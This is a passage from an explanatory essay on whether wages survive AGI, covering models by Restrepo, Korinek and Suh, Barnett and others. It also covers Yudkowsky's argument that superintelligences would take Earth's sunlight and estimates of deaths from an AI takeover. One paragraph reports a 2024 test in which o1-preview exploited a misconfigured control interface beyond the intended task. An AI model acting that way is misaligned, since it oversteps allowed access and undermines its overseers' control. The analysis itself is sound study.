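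Supplementary work pays less than that ceiling. Suppose it would take 100 units of compute to replace an hour of a musician's playing. If musicians earned more than 0.91 of a dinner an hour, it would be cheaper to replace them. Restrepo argues that some work is not automated because so many people already do it that their pay is too low to justify using compute. Such jobs may be stable, but their pay cannot keep rising with output.

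The model supports part of Smith's reply to his critics. A unit of compute always has another use, so neither its value nor wages fall to zero. But the value of compute does not rise without limit, and in the version where a shortage of compute limits automation, it falls steadily and settles at A.

As with the meals and components, making AI more efficient does not by itself reduce what people can buy. If the AI needed a tenth as much compute for both goods, a person would still earn 0.91 of a dinner for an hour of winemaking. That pay would fall if the AI improved only at making wine.

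Wages rise if AI also does research that makes the whole economy more productive. In an extension of the model, technology multiplies every term in the equation, including the pay of production workers. Suppose a fourfold increase in compute doubles the level of technology. In the long run, output then rises about eightfold and those workers' pay doubles, so they get richer while their share of income keeps shrinking. Restrepo also finds that research should have priority early on, and he suggests in the slides that heavy demand for compute from such uses may keep AI out of other jobs for a time. This is close to what Smith predicts, except that it is temporary.

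### The human share of all compute

Restrepo uses estimates of the brain's computing power to suggest how far the workers' share could fall. He takes a brain to perform 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion people together would perform 8 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁷. He puts the present capacity of computers at 10²¹, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. On those figures, human brains together have at least 80,000 times as much computing power as machines.

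In the long run, he says, machine compute could reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, a figure he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The human share of the total would then be between 8 × 10⁻²⁹ and 8 × 10⁻²⁷, or less than one part in 10²⁶. The conclusion would hold with far less compute, since at 10³⁰ operations a second the human share would already be between 0.008% and 0.8%. If capacity kept growing at Emberson's rate of 3.3 times a year from Restrepo's present figure, machines would match the combined computing power of all human brains in about 9 years on the low estimate of the brain's computing power and about 13 on the high one.

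These comparisons are rough because the model depends on how much compute a person's job takes, which may differ greatly from what the brain uses. Epoch estimates that chips shipped through 2027 could run tens of millions of agents, which suggests that some jobs need much less compute than the brain uses. If so, machines would overtake people sooner.

### Better off than in which economy?

Restrepo finds that workers as a group always earn at least as much in total as they would in an economy without AGI. He imagines moving a small group of workers with a typical mix of skills into a zone without AI, where they produce as people did before. A competitive economy already gets the most output from its resources, so this move cannot raise output. The workers must therefore add, and earn, at least as much outside the zone as they would make inside it. In the example, ten people working for an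 hour would make five dinners inside the zone, while their work adds 9.1 outside it.

The result applies to total wages, so an individual worker may still lose. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, and Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for anything else. The comparison is with an economy that has no compute, where computers can't do any human work, whereas people today already work beside much automation, which has made many of them more productive.

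Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari and Omeed Maghzian (2025) comment on the chapter in *Discussion*. Their main doubt about the chapter's claim that workers gain is whether workers would gain by going from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite earlier work by Thompson and David Autor, which found that wages fall when automation takes over the most expert part of a job. They also question whether workers would receive the value of what they add, since owners of AI might gain enough political power to divide income in some other way.

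They also object to some of the model's equations. The model assumes that doubling labour and compute doubles output, for instance, but rare earth minerals could still limit production. People also change what they buy as they get richer, and some work, such as sport, may lose its value when a machine does it. However, they think Restrepo's growth results would hold even if AI couldn't do every job, as long as it could do a set of tasks that can make output grow without limit by themselves.

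They also doubt that compute will keep growing as the model assumes. Microprocessors improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but by 4% a year in 2015–2018. Graphics chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models, compared with 45-fold from more efficient hardware, but algorithms have limits too. They argue that if costs fall slowly, automation may remain uneconomical for so long that compute stops growing. Smith's condition would then hold without a law.

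As evidence, Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Epoch estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by about 92% a year since 2023, much faster than that analysis assumed. But building a vision system for one workplace involves other costs, which may fall more slowly.

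Restrepo finds that wages on the way to full automation depend on what holds automation back. When compute is scarce, total wages rise continuously, and AI first takes over the work that needs the least compute. Pay for a particular skill falls gradually during this process. If slow progress in algorithms is the constraint instead, AI takes over each task as soon as it can do it. Pay for a skill may then drop suddenly, and always does when AI takes over the last task the skill covers, because the skill is no longer scarce.

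Smith also worries that comparative advantage could change faster than people can retrain. If medicine became a job for AI and then went back to people ten years later, medical schools might have declined in the meantime.

### Wages can collapse before AI does everything

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how far wages might fall from today's level. It divides all work into small tasks that differ in complexity. Machines can do every task below a level of complexity that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. In any task that machines can do, a unit of capital (machines of every kind) does as much as a unit of labour.

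As long as human-only tasks are plentiful, workers are scarce and earn more than machines. As machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into the remaining ones, while the available capital spreads over more. Eventually each human-only task has as much labour as each automated task has capital. From then on, an extra worker adds no more than an extra machine and earns the same. This happens when the automated share of tasks equals capital's share of the two inputs combined. With ten units of capital to one of labour, that is 10 out of 11 tasks.

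Korinek and Suh give an example of this case in which tasks substitute poorly for one another. Their formulas give the following figures, where output and the wage both equal 1 when nothing is automated.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1 |

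The wage falls by about 85% from its peak, and people still have tasks that no machine can do throughout the fall. In the last row, workers earn exactly what they earned when nothing was automated. Restrepo's comparison is therefore only a weak assurance, because workers can be no worse off than in an economy without AI and still lose most of what automation had brought them.

Smith cites the paper as a formal treatment of his own argument. He reads it as predicting that wages will collapse suddenly but incompletely at the very end, when AI takes over the last task, and that comparative advantage will still let people earn something afterward. The paper does predict that people will still earn something, but in its example wages begin to fall when machines still can't do 17% of tasks.

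More capital can delay or reverse the fall in wages, because workers become scarce again when machines multiply. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. In their model, wages may rise forever if there is always a large enough supply of tasks too complex for machines. If machines can eventually do everything, wages collapse however much people save. They simulated AGI arriving in 5 years and in 20, and in both cases wages collapsed as full automation approached. In another scenario, a burst of automation leaves many hard tasks that take much longer to automate, and wages collapse and later recover.

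They also consider compute as a special kind of capital. It may earn very high returns at first, as in Smith's example, but once investors have built enough of it, it may earn the same return as any other capital. They say this adjustment could take a long time.

### When the price of AI sets the wage

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) explicitly models the link between wages and the price of AI. It divides workers into three groups. AI can replace the first group, which includes customer service staff and routine programmers. The second group, such as machine learning engineers, builds AI and also works alongside it. The third group, such as doctors and teachers, works with AI but doesn't build it.

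An employer can hire a worker from the first group or buy the same work from an AI, so while the economy is adopting AI, that worker's wage equals the price of the AI. As AI becomes more productive, its price falls and the wage falls with it. The other two groups earn more. According to the paper, retraining does not narrow the gap between the first two groups' wages during this period, because moving people into building AI also makes AI cheaper. It does move more people into the higher-paid of the two groups.

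With the parameter values in one illustration, the first group's wages fall by about 45% during the transition while total output rises by about 10%. Their wages then rise with output, but they return to their starting level only after a further sixfold rise, approximately, in AI productivity. This recovery depends on AI firms still needing these workers to help build AI. In the other illustration, where only the second group builds AI, the first group's wages keep falling. An AI that could do every kind of work would remove the need for either group.

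Jackson and Kanik also find that wages in the first group fall less if a single firm controls AI. The monopolist keeps the price of AI up by selling less of it, which limits AI without limiting people, as Smith's condition requires. But the economy produces less than it would under competition, and the monopolist takes part of the output as profit.

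## Competition for land and energy

Smith's case for well-paid work relies on a shortage of compute, which people can live without. They cannot live without land and energy.

A shortage of chips makes AI's time expensive, which leaves work for people, and it doesn't directly affect the price of food. A shortage of land or electricity also makes AI's time expensive, but it raises the cost of living too, because people and the owners of AI bid for the same resources. Suppose a plot of land can either grow one person's food or hold solar panels and AI equipment that earn $500 a day after every cost except the land. The AI's owner can pay the landowner nearly $500 a day, while the person, whose work sells for $200 a day, can offer at most $200. The person still has a comparative advantage, and an employer who will pay for it, but cannot afford to eat. Ricardo's example leaves out this possibility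 because labour is its only input.

Smith accepts the point. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* he wrote that if making more compute took only more energy, starving people to run more AI could make economic sense. AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel, manufactured goods or food. He offers two precedents in which, he says, market forces sent local resources to rich people far away. Agribusiness uses most of the water in the Colorado River, and households in the area sometimes run short. In India in the late 1800s, the growing of cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions.

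The Indian case is the closer parallel. A landless labourer who was able and willing to work could still starve if the land went to export crops and grain cost more than a day's pay. The Colorado case is weaker evidence about prices, because legal rights to the water, some more than a century old, largely determine who gets it.

### Wages when land is fixed

In January 2025 the researcher Matthew Barnett used a standard model of production to show how a fixed factor such as land could push wages down. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, which he wrote, includes the equation

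Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

where Y is output, L is labour, K is capital, W is land and A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. The reasoning behind this is that an exact copy of the Earth, with the same workers, tools and fields, would produce as much as the original. But investment cannot produce a second Earth. W stands for land or any other essential input that investment cannot increase, so it stays the same while labour and capital grow.

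AGI enters the equation as labour. If AI can do all the work people do, each AI worker adds to L just as another person would. In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labour, which here is

wage = a × Y / L

If labour and capital both grow by a factor of s while land and technology stay fixed, output grows by a factor of s^(a+b), which is s^(1−c). The wage is output per worker times a constant, so it changes by a factor of s^(1−c) / s, or s^(−c). More AI workers with more machines produce more in total, but each worker has less land to work with, so each one adds less.

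The exponent c is also the share of income that goes to landowners. If c is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital halves the wage, unless technology also improves enough to double A.

Rent behaves differently. The rent of a unit of land is c × Y / W, and dividing it by the wage gives the rent in hours of work:

rent in hours = (c / a) × (L / W)

A does not appear, because better technology raises wages and rent in the same proportion. A thousandfold increase in labour therefore raises the rent on land a thousandfold, measured in hours of work, however fast technology improves. The table uses c = 0.1.

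| Growth in labour and capital | Wage if technology does not improve (1 = today) | Growth in A needed to keep the wage at 1 | Growth in the rent of land, in hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.79 | 1.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 0.50 | 2-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 1 million-fold | 0.25 | 4-fold | 1 million-fold |
| 1 billion-fold | 0.13 | 8-fold | 1 billion-fold |

The wage column shows how much an hour of work buys of goods in general, and it falls slowly. With this value of c and no improvement in technology, labour and capital would have to grow to 10²⁰ times their present amount to cut the wage to a hundredth of its present level. If c were 0.3, the thousandfold increase would cut the wage by 87% instead of 50%. The rent column is the same for any value of c.

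Barnett also considers a faster route to low wages, in which AI workers multiply more quickly than the buildings, roads and machines they need. He notes that doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking, while the world's computing capacity doubles every few years. If labour's exponent is 0.6, ten times as many workers sharing the same capital and land would each earn 60% less. But he calls this version imprecise and potentially misleading, because AI would also help to build the infrastructure and improve the technology. In his main argument, everything except the fixed factor can grow.

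### Food

People have to eat, so they cannot avoid buying what land produces. Suppose a day's food costs one hour's pay, with 12 minutes' pay going to the landowner and 48 to labour and machines. After the thousandfold increase in the table, land costs a thousand times as many hours of work. If farmers still used the same amount of land, labour and machinery for each meal, the landowner's share would rise from 12 minutes to 200 hours, and nobody could earn a day's food in a day.

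Farmers would respond by using more labour and machines on each acre. If farming followed the same kind of equation as the whole economy, with land making up a fifth of the cost, a day's food would cost about four hours' pay. People could live on that, though they could afford much less food than before. The actual cost would be between these figures, depending on how easily other inputs can replace land.

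Better crops would help too. If farmers cannot economise on land, growing ten times as much food per acre would cut the landowner's part from 200 hours to 20, and growing a hundred times as much would cut it to 2. Progress elsewhere in the economy would not reduce it. Food per acre would have to rise about as fast as the number of AI workers to keep the price in hours where it started.

Factories might one day make food from electricity with very little land, but they would need at least as much energy as the food contains. A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that would cost 24 cents, a tiny part of the day's pay for someone who earns $200 a day. It would use up the whole day's pay only if energy became more than 800 times as expensive relative to human work. The thousandfold rise in the example would be enough if energy were the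 fixed factor.

Barnett describes an extreme version of this competition, in which land anywhere in the solar system could hold computer hardware instead of crops. A large enough population of AIs would then push up the price of land, and even people with jobs might not earn enough to buy food.

He also explains why starvation would not bring wages back up. In farming societies before the Industrial Revolution, workers died when pay fell below subsistence, so labour became scarcer and pay recovered. If AI can do the same work, the supply of labour does not shrink when people die. AI workers can multiply until pay barely covers the cost of running one, which might be well below the cost of feeding a person.

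Wages could fall below what a person needs to live on even if an AI used as much power as a human body. An AI that ran on 100 watts and worked at a person's speed would use 0.8 kilowatt-hours in eight hours of work. A person needs 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day to do the same work, because the body also uses energy while resting. If competition pushed pay down to the AI's energy cost, the person would earn a third of the energy needed to stay alive.

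### Faster innovation and its limits

However, AI would also speed up research, which could keep wages from falling. In the equation, wages hold steady if A grows by a factor of s^c, which is modest when c is small. If labour and capital grew by 30% a year and c were 0.1, technology would have to improve by about 2.7% a year. If they grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, the rate Emberson found for AI computing capacity, technology would have to improve by about 13% a year. That is very fast by historical standards, but an economy with that many AI researchers would also be unprecedented.

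Barnett agrees that this could keep wages up for many years, even after AGI is widely used. Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth absorbed the gains from better technology and kept most people near subsistence. Afterwards, innovation outpaced population growth and wages rose. AI that did research might extend that period, because more researchers make more discoveries. He also expects temporary help from things such as laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer human workers, and reluctance to trust AI with decisions in government and management.

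In the long run, he expects technology to stop improving. He calculates that productivity growth of only 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and he thinks physical limits rule this out. Once technology approaches those limits, A stops rising, and more AI workers on the same land push wages down with nothing to offset the fall.

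This argument suggests that productivity growth will eventually end, but not when. Productivity could rise for centuries before reaching a limit, and the wage would still be above today's level if A had risen by a factor of more than s^c. The supply of AI is also finite, because AI needs land and energy. Whether wages end up above or below subsistence depends on how much productivity and the supply of AI have grown by the time growth stops, and on how much land a meal then needs.

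An economy near the limits of technology would also be immensely rich, and feeding everyone would probably take a tiny fraction of its output. Barnett's model is consistent with this, but it shows how little of that output people might be able to buy with their wages.

He gives a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He calls these figures guesses, and they cannot be derived from the equation, which contains no dates. He considers the 20-year figure somewhat low because he hopes technology will raise the value of human work for a time. The forecasts cover only wages. He is broadly optimistic about living standards, because people might have investments, government support or charity, but he does not rule out that they could lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution.

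### How closely AI replaces people

Barnett's result requires AI that can do every job, an essential input that cannot grow, and AI workers that are close to perfect substitutes for people. Without a fixed input, increasing AI workers and capital in the same proportion leaves wages unchanged, just as a larger population with proportionally more tools would earn the same pay per person.

Owners of land and other natural resources receive a fairly small share of income today, which suggests that the fixed factor has had only a weak effect on wages so far. The equation assumes that their share stays at c however crowded the economy becomes. If other inputs could not easily replace land, the share would grow as land became scarcer, and wages would fall faster than in the table.

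Economists can quantify the requirement that AI closely replace people using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers swap one input for another. At an elasticity of 10, a 1% rise in the cost of human work relative to AI leads employers to use about 10% less human work relative to AI. For perfect substitutes, the elasticity is infinite.

Suppose the number of people stays the same while AI and machines, which already do most of the work, grow by a factor of s. The human wage then changes by a factor of about s^(1/σ − c), where σ is the elasticity. The wage rises if σ is less than 1/c, which is 10 when c is 0.1. With an elasticity of 5, a thousandfold increase in AI and machines would double the wage instead of halving it.

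So wages could rise even if AI could do every kind of work, as long as its work was not quite interchangeable with a person's. One reason it might not be is that some customers want a human musician or nurse. But land would still become harder to afford. In the example with an elasticity of 5, the rent of land, measured in hours of work, would rise about 250-fold while the wage doubled. Workers could buy many more manufactured goods but much less land.

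Wages can also fall without a shortage of land. Suppose AI equipment earns four times the return that investors used to get on the tools people work with. Investors will then stop replacing those tools until the few that remain earn as much as the AI equipment. If capital receives a third of income in the work people do, each worker ends up with an eighth of the tools and half the pay. Technology that let each worker do the work of two would restore the old pay. In this example, wages hold steady if the technology that helps human workers improves half as fast as AI equipment does, and rise if it improves faster.

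### Limits on data centres

Smith expects most governments to stop AI from using too much energy when human lives are at stake, either by limiting its use of resources or by taxing its owners. He thinks it unlikely that a few owners with armies of robots could overthrow governments and let everyone else starve. When he republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he wrote that the real economic danger of AI was that it might leave too little land and energy for people, which is why he now favours some legal limit on data centres.

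In the example of the plot, a law that kept the land for food would remove the $500 bid, and the rent would fall to what other food growers would pay. The law would limit AI and not people, as Smith's argument requires. It would also cost whatever the AI could have earned there, so the pressure to repeal it would grow as AI improved. A tax on the AI's owner would leave the land with the AI and give people money to buy food grown elsewhere, but they would need enough money to outbid AI for the land where that food is grown. A limit in one country would not fully protect people who buy imported food, because its price also depends on the demand for land in other countries.

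Data centres still use a small share of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that they had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the total, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. These figures include data centres that do not run AI. The share is much higher in some places, such as Ireland, where data centres used more than a fifth of metered electricity in 2024. In December 2025 the Irish energy regulator decided that new data centres must provide generation or storage to match the capacity they request. A 2025 Texas law requires new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more to accept being cut off in a grid emergency.

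These rules show that governments will restrict data centres when they strain a local grid. They show little about the long run, because wires and power stations are not fixed factors. Once investment adds more of them, the reason for the restriction disappears. Data centres also do not yet compete for energy on the scale that Barnett's argument requires. They used an average of about 47 gigawatts of electricity in 2024, while about 170 million gigawatts of sunlight strike the Earth. If their use kept growing at the rate the agency projected for 2024 to 2030, it would take about 75 years to reach 1% of that sunlight, though AI's growth could be much faster or slower over such a long period.

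### Sunlight

A limit on data centres protects people only if someone can enforce it. Yudkowsky's best-known argument about trade concerns superintelligences that nobody can restrain. He made it in 2024 to answer supporters of faster AI development who claimed that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, published it as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*.

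He imagines superintelligences surrounding the Sun with equipment that collects all its light. To keep Earth alive, they would have to leave a gap. The Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres. The share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere at that distance:

(6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

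Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to the fortune of the French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, which he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is about $77. Arnault would not notice losing $77, but he does not give it to everyone who asks. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence with no interest in people would also have no reason to give up even a tiny part of its income for them.

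People might offer to pay for sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this with trying to sell Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if the cookie were worth more than $77 to Arnault, he would not pay that much, because he could buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people could pay for their sunlight only if they could use it to make goods worth more to the superintelligence than what it could make with the same light. Ricardo's theorem does not imply that they could, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

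The meals and components example shows why. A person cooks 16 meals in eight hours, and the AI could cook them in just under ten minutes. Suppose the light that keeps the person alive for a day could instead run the AI for an hour. The person has the same comparative advantage in meals whoever controls the light. If the person owns the light and the AI cannot take it, the AI is better off buying the meals than cooking them. If the AI decides who gets the light, leaving it to the person gives up an hour of AI work to save just under ten minutes.

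The person could pay for the light only if the amount needed for a day's upkeep would run the AI for less than ten minutes. If the AI became ten times better at everything without using more energy, the limit would drop to one minute, but the person's body would need as much energy as before. Progress in AI therefore makes it harder for people to earn enough to buy the sunlight they need, although it leaves their comparative advantage unchanged.

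In the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter objected that it never shows that people would have nothing valuable to sell. Workers routinely sell billionaires things worth far more than $77. The objection is fair, since the essay shows only that the theorem doesn't guarantee a sale. But anyone who relies on trade to save Earth has to show that people's goods would be worth more than the light used to make them. The commenter's other main reply was that killing people would have drawbacks for the AI, such as resistance and a loss of trust among other AIs, but that concerns whether the AI would take the light by force.

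Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion is a minimum. Earth moves, so collectors that could not steer out of the way would have to leave a ring open along its whole orbit. The ring would be about 4 parts in 100,000 of the sphere, equivalent to about $7 million of Arnault's fortune. Another commenter pointed out that waste heat from the collectors would warm the Earth unless the superintelligence redirected or blocked it. A third argued that a superintelligence that could reach other stars would have vastly more resources than one Sun provides, so sparing Earth's sunlight would take a far smaller share of them. On any of these estimates, the share is small but greater than zero, which is enough for Yudkowsky's argument.

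Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the light. He cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1-preview model had to break into a computer that had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface, started a new copy of the target and had it display the file the model was looking for. He expects training on harder problems to produce more of this persistence, and expects companies to replace any AI too easygoing to be profitable.

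Commenters gave the Go program AlphaGo as a counterexample. It learned to win regardless of margin, and often gave away points late in games it was certain to win. An AI with a goal it could finish might similarly stop collecting sunlight. Yudkowsky answers that an AI with many goals would keep collecting it if more energy always helped even one of them slightly. One such AI among many would be enough, unless the others restrained it.

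### Whether slight concern would be enough

If Earth's sunlight is such a small share of an AI's resources, the AI would need to care about people only a little to leave it to them. An AI that devoted a billionth of its resources to human welfare would be giving up about twice that share. Participants in the discussion noted that the AI researcher Paul Christiano had argued superintelligences might care about people a little, and complained that Yudkowsky had not answered him. They also pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77.

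Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Arnault gives to causes of his own choosing. A superintelligence willing to give away a billionth of its resources would have many possible uses for them, and nothing guarantees that people would come first. One commenter imagined a later AI refusing to save Earth because earlier AI models had as good a claim to its charity. Others answered that people stand out because they already exist, and that humans set aside land for national parks that they could use for something else. Another reply was that the parks are mostly land of little economic value, which people keep for their own enjoyment.

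An AI that cares a little about people might not care enough to keep them alive. If a superintelligence were taking the Earth apart to build collectors, air and food would become expensive, and an AI willing to pay only a dollar for a person's survival would let the person die. An AI might also care about something related to people that does not require keeping them alive, such as running simulations of them. Some participants feared that an AI with a distorted concern for people might treat them in ways worse than death.

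None of this supports the claim that trade would protect people. If an AI leaves Earth its light because it cares about people, they do not need to sell it anything. Yudkowsky notes that he is arguing against relying on the size of the solar system, and that a wish to preserve humanity would be a different matter. Eight billion people at 100 watts each need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that strikes the Earth, so an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so even with few of the solar system's resources.

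Estimates differ widely on what an AI with little concern for people would do. A commenter on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* asked how many more resources an AI would gain by killing everyone, and put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions closer to 50% than 99%. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which describes the subject as very speculative, concludes that large fractions of people would die if misaligned AIs took over, but that literal extinction seems unlikely.

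## When dealing with people costs more than their work is worth

An AI that left people their land and sunlight might still not trade with them. Ricardo's theorem leaves out transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, giving instructions, checking the work and enforcing the agreement. These costs weaken the premise that an AI pursuing its own ends will trade with people, because the AI gains only if the trade saves it more than the price and the transaction costs combined.

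Suppose an hour of a person's work saves an AI $5 of compute. To get that hour, the AI spends $1 on instructions, $2 on checking the work and $2 on correcting it, and loses $3 because the rest of a project has to wait. These costs total $8, so even if the person worked for free, the AI would be $3 worse off than if it had done the job itself. This is true even if the person has a comparative advantage in the job.

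A wage that is positive but too low to live on is a different problem. The table assumes that a person needs $1 an hour to stay alive.

| Compute an hour of work saves | Cost of dealing with the person | Most the AI would pay for the hour |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | $5 |
| $5 | $4.50 | $0.50 |
| $5 | $8 | Nothing, unless the person paid it $3 |

A job at $0.50 an hour doesn't pay enough to live on. Someone with savings could still take it, and a subsidy of $0.50 an hour would make up the difference. In the last row, a subsidy would have to cover the AI's $3 loss before the person earned anything. Without a subsidy, even the weak conclusion that people will always have something to sell is false for this buyer.

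AI progress could make the problem better or worse. In the example of meals and components, an hour of a person's cooking saves the AI about 68 seconds at most. If dealing with the cook takes 30 seconds of the AI's time, 38 seconds of gain remain to share. An AI ten times as fast at making everything saves only about 7 seconds. If it also instructs the cook and checks the work ten times as fast, dealing takes 3 seconds and the trade is still worthwhile. But people don't read, speak or cook any faster, and if keeping pace with them still takes the AI 30 seconds, the trade stops. The AI can run other tasks while it waits for a person, but the delay holds up anything that depends on the result.

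People could avoid some of these costs by selling goods instead of hours. Someone who buys meals has to check them but doesn't have to manage the cook. AI agents might also eliminate the costs of finding partners and making contracts, according to speculation by Shahidi and colleagues (2025) cited in *Organizing Intelligence*. That would not remove the costs of slow or faulty work.

### Newman and Smith

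The blogger Steve Newman raised the problem of transaction costs within days of Smith's original March 2024 post. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, he accepted Smith's account of comparative advantage but argued that it relies on assumptions that would fail in an economy full of highly capable AI. He objected that people's work would be of lower quality, that dealing with them would take too much overhead, and that jobs might change too quickly for people to keep up.

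Newman wrote that he would not want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, and that nobody would have a person drive a delivery van if AI drove much more safely. In Ricardo's example, labour is the only input, so a less productive worker wastes no other inputs. Most jobs use other valuable inputs, and AI may get more out of them. Suppose an operating theatre costs $2,000 an hour, and a human surgeon needs two hours for an operation that an AI finishes in one. If hiring the human saves $500 of compute, the extra hour in the theatre costs $2,000, four times the saving.

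In an example from a forum discussion of trade with superintelligence, a toddler offers to cook dinner with $77 of ingredients. The toddler probably has a comparative advantage in cooking, because they could produce almost nothing else in that time. Suppose cooking would take a parent an hour worth $40, and the toddler ruins half of all dinners. The expected waste is $38.50, which leaves $1.50 to pay the toddler. If the parent also spends 15 minutes supervising, worth $10, the family loses $8.50 even if the toddler works for free. One participant objected that work of negative value falls outside the theory of comparative advantage. That is true, and for the same reason the theory cannot show that an AI would hire anyone.

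Newman argued that for many jobs, an AI could finish the work in less time than he would need to explain it to a person. A commenter on his post replied that AI's time would be too valuable for such jobs, because AIs would be busy with things like fusion research and curing diseases. This reply holds when a human customer does the explaining. If the explanation takes $10 of the customer's time and an AI would charge $500 for the job, the customer should hire the person. But when an AI does the explaining, a rise in the value of its time applies equally to the time it spends explaining and the time it saves. If instructing a person takes an AI longer than doing the job, it will do the job itself however scarce AI becomes.

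A related worry is that jobs may change before employers recover the cost of training, which they normally spread over months or years. Suppose training costs $100, and each hour of work then saves $5 of compute and costs $1 to check. The employer needs 25 hours to recover the training cost, even if it pays no wage. If the job changes after 20 hours, the employer loses at least $20. Smith himself had raised a similar worry about retraining, and Newman complained that he had not let it affect his conclusion.

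Newman and Smith then discussed the question by email, and Newman published the messages in *Conversation with Noah Smith*. They barely touched on these objections. Newman asked why a "planetary overlord" who cared only about material wealth would feed and house people when the same resources could build more chip factories. Smith compared this to a textbook case in which one person is born owning everything and everyone else starves. He said he did not know whether turning energy into compute would stay hard enough in the long run to limit AI. Newman doubted that Rock's Law would limit it, since the world could keep building older-generation chip factories if the next generation cost too much, and Smith agreed that this was possible.

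They ended by agreeing with Smith that people should have plenty of work if AI is limited, either naturally or by law. Without such a limit, governments could distribute wealth, for example by nationalising natural resources and paying the proceeds to everyone, as Alaska does with part of its oil income. With neither, a potentially large part of the population could fall into poverty, though Smith added that this danger arises only if AI replaces human skills across the board.

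Their agreement leaves out quality and overhead. Smith also commented on a fuller written version of Newman's argument, but the published emails don't include those comments. Judging by the examples above, the agreement is too favorable to Smith. A limit on AI makes each hour of compute more valuable, but an AI that needs more time to instruct a person than to do the job would still not hire anyone for it.

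### Ants and bees

A common reply to the suggestion that AI might trade with people is that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace's *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023) disputes the usual explanation for this, which is that ants have nothing people want and couldn't simply take. Grace thinks ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chasing away other insects, and carrying adhesive to cracks. People can't get most of this by force, since the most they can do is kill the ants and take their crumbs.

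She estimated what ants might charge for cleaning. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants would need 2 kilograms of food, or about $3 of sugar. She allowed $5 a day to make the work more attractive than foraging. If a colony of meat ants takes three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small Australian marsupial, it moves about 70 grams a day, which she guessed was more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. These are rough guesses, but the difference in cost is large enough to suggest that the trade would be worthwhile.

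According to Grace, even a very simple deal with ants would benefit both sides, such as a plate of honey in the garden if all the ants leave the house. She argues that people don't make such deals because they can't tell ants what they want or offer to pay for it. Ants may also lack the concepts, or the memory and stable identity, to keep a promise they made five minutes earlier. AI will be able to talk to people, so she concludes that the main obstacle to trade with ants won't apply to trade between people and AI.

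Language removes some transaction costs, but an AI would still have to wait for people, check their work and replace what they spoil. Ants can do things that people cannot do at all, such as crawl through a narrow pipe. Grace grants that at some point people will be less useful to AI than ants could be to us if we could communicate with them, and she wonders whether AI might want to trade with ants for longer than with people. In her example, people and ants miss out on very large gains because they cannot arrange a trade. The gains from human work might be much smaller, so much smaller transaction costs could prevent an AI from trading with people.

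She also observes that even an unskilled creature can help by getting out of the way. That would give people something to offer an AI with no use for their work. But the AI would have no reason to pay them more for leaving than it would cost to remove them.

Beekeepers don't need to communicate with bees to benefit from their work, because bees make honey and pollinate crops anyway. In return, the bees get a hive, some protection from disease and predators, and often sugar syrup to replace the honey the keeper takes. The keeper sets these terms, chooses the orchard where the bees will work, and may replace the queen or clip her wing so that a swarm cannot go far. Bees can sometimes leave for a hollow tree, which gives keepers a reason to provide a decent hive. Before hives with removable frames spread in the nineteenth century, European beekeepers commonly killed colonies with sulphur fumes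 to get the honey. Honey was valuable then too, but keepers had no easy way to take it without killing the colony.

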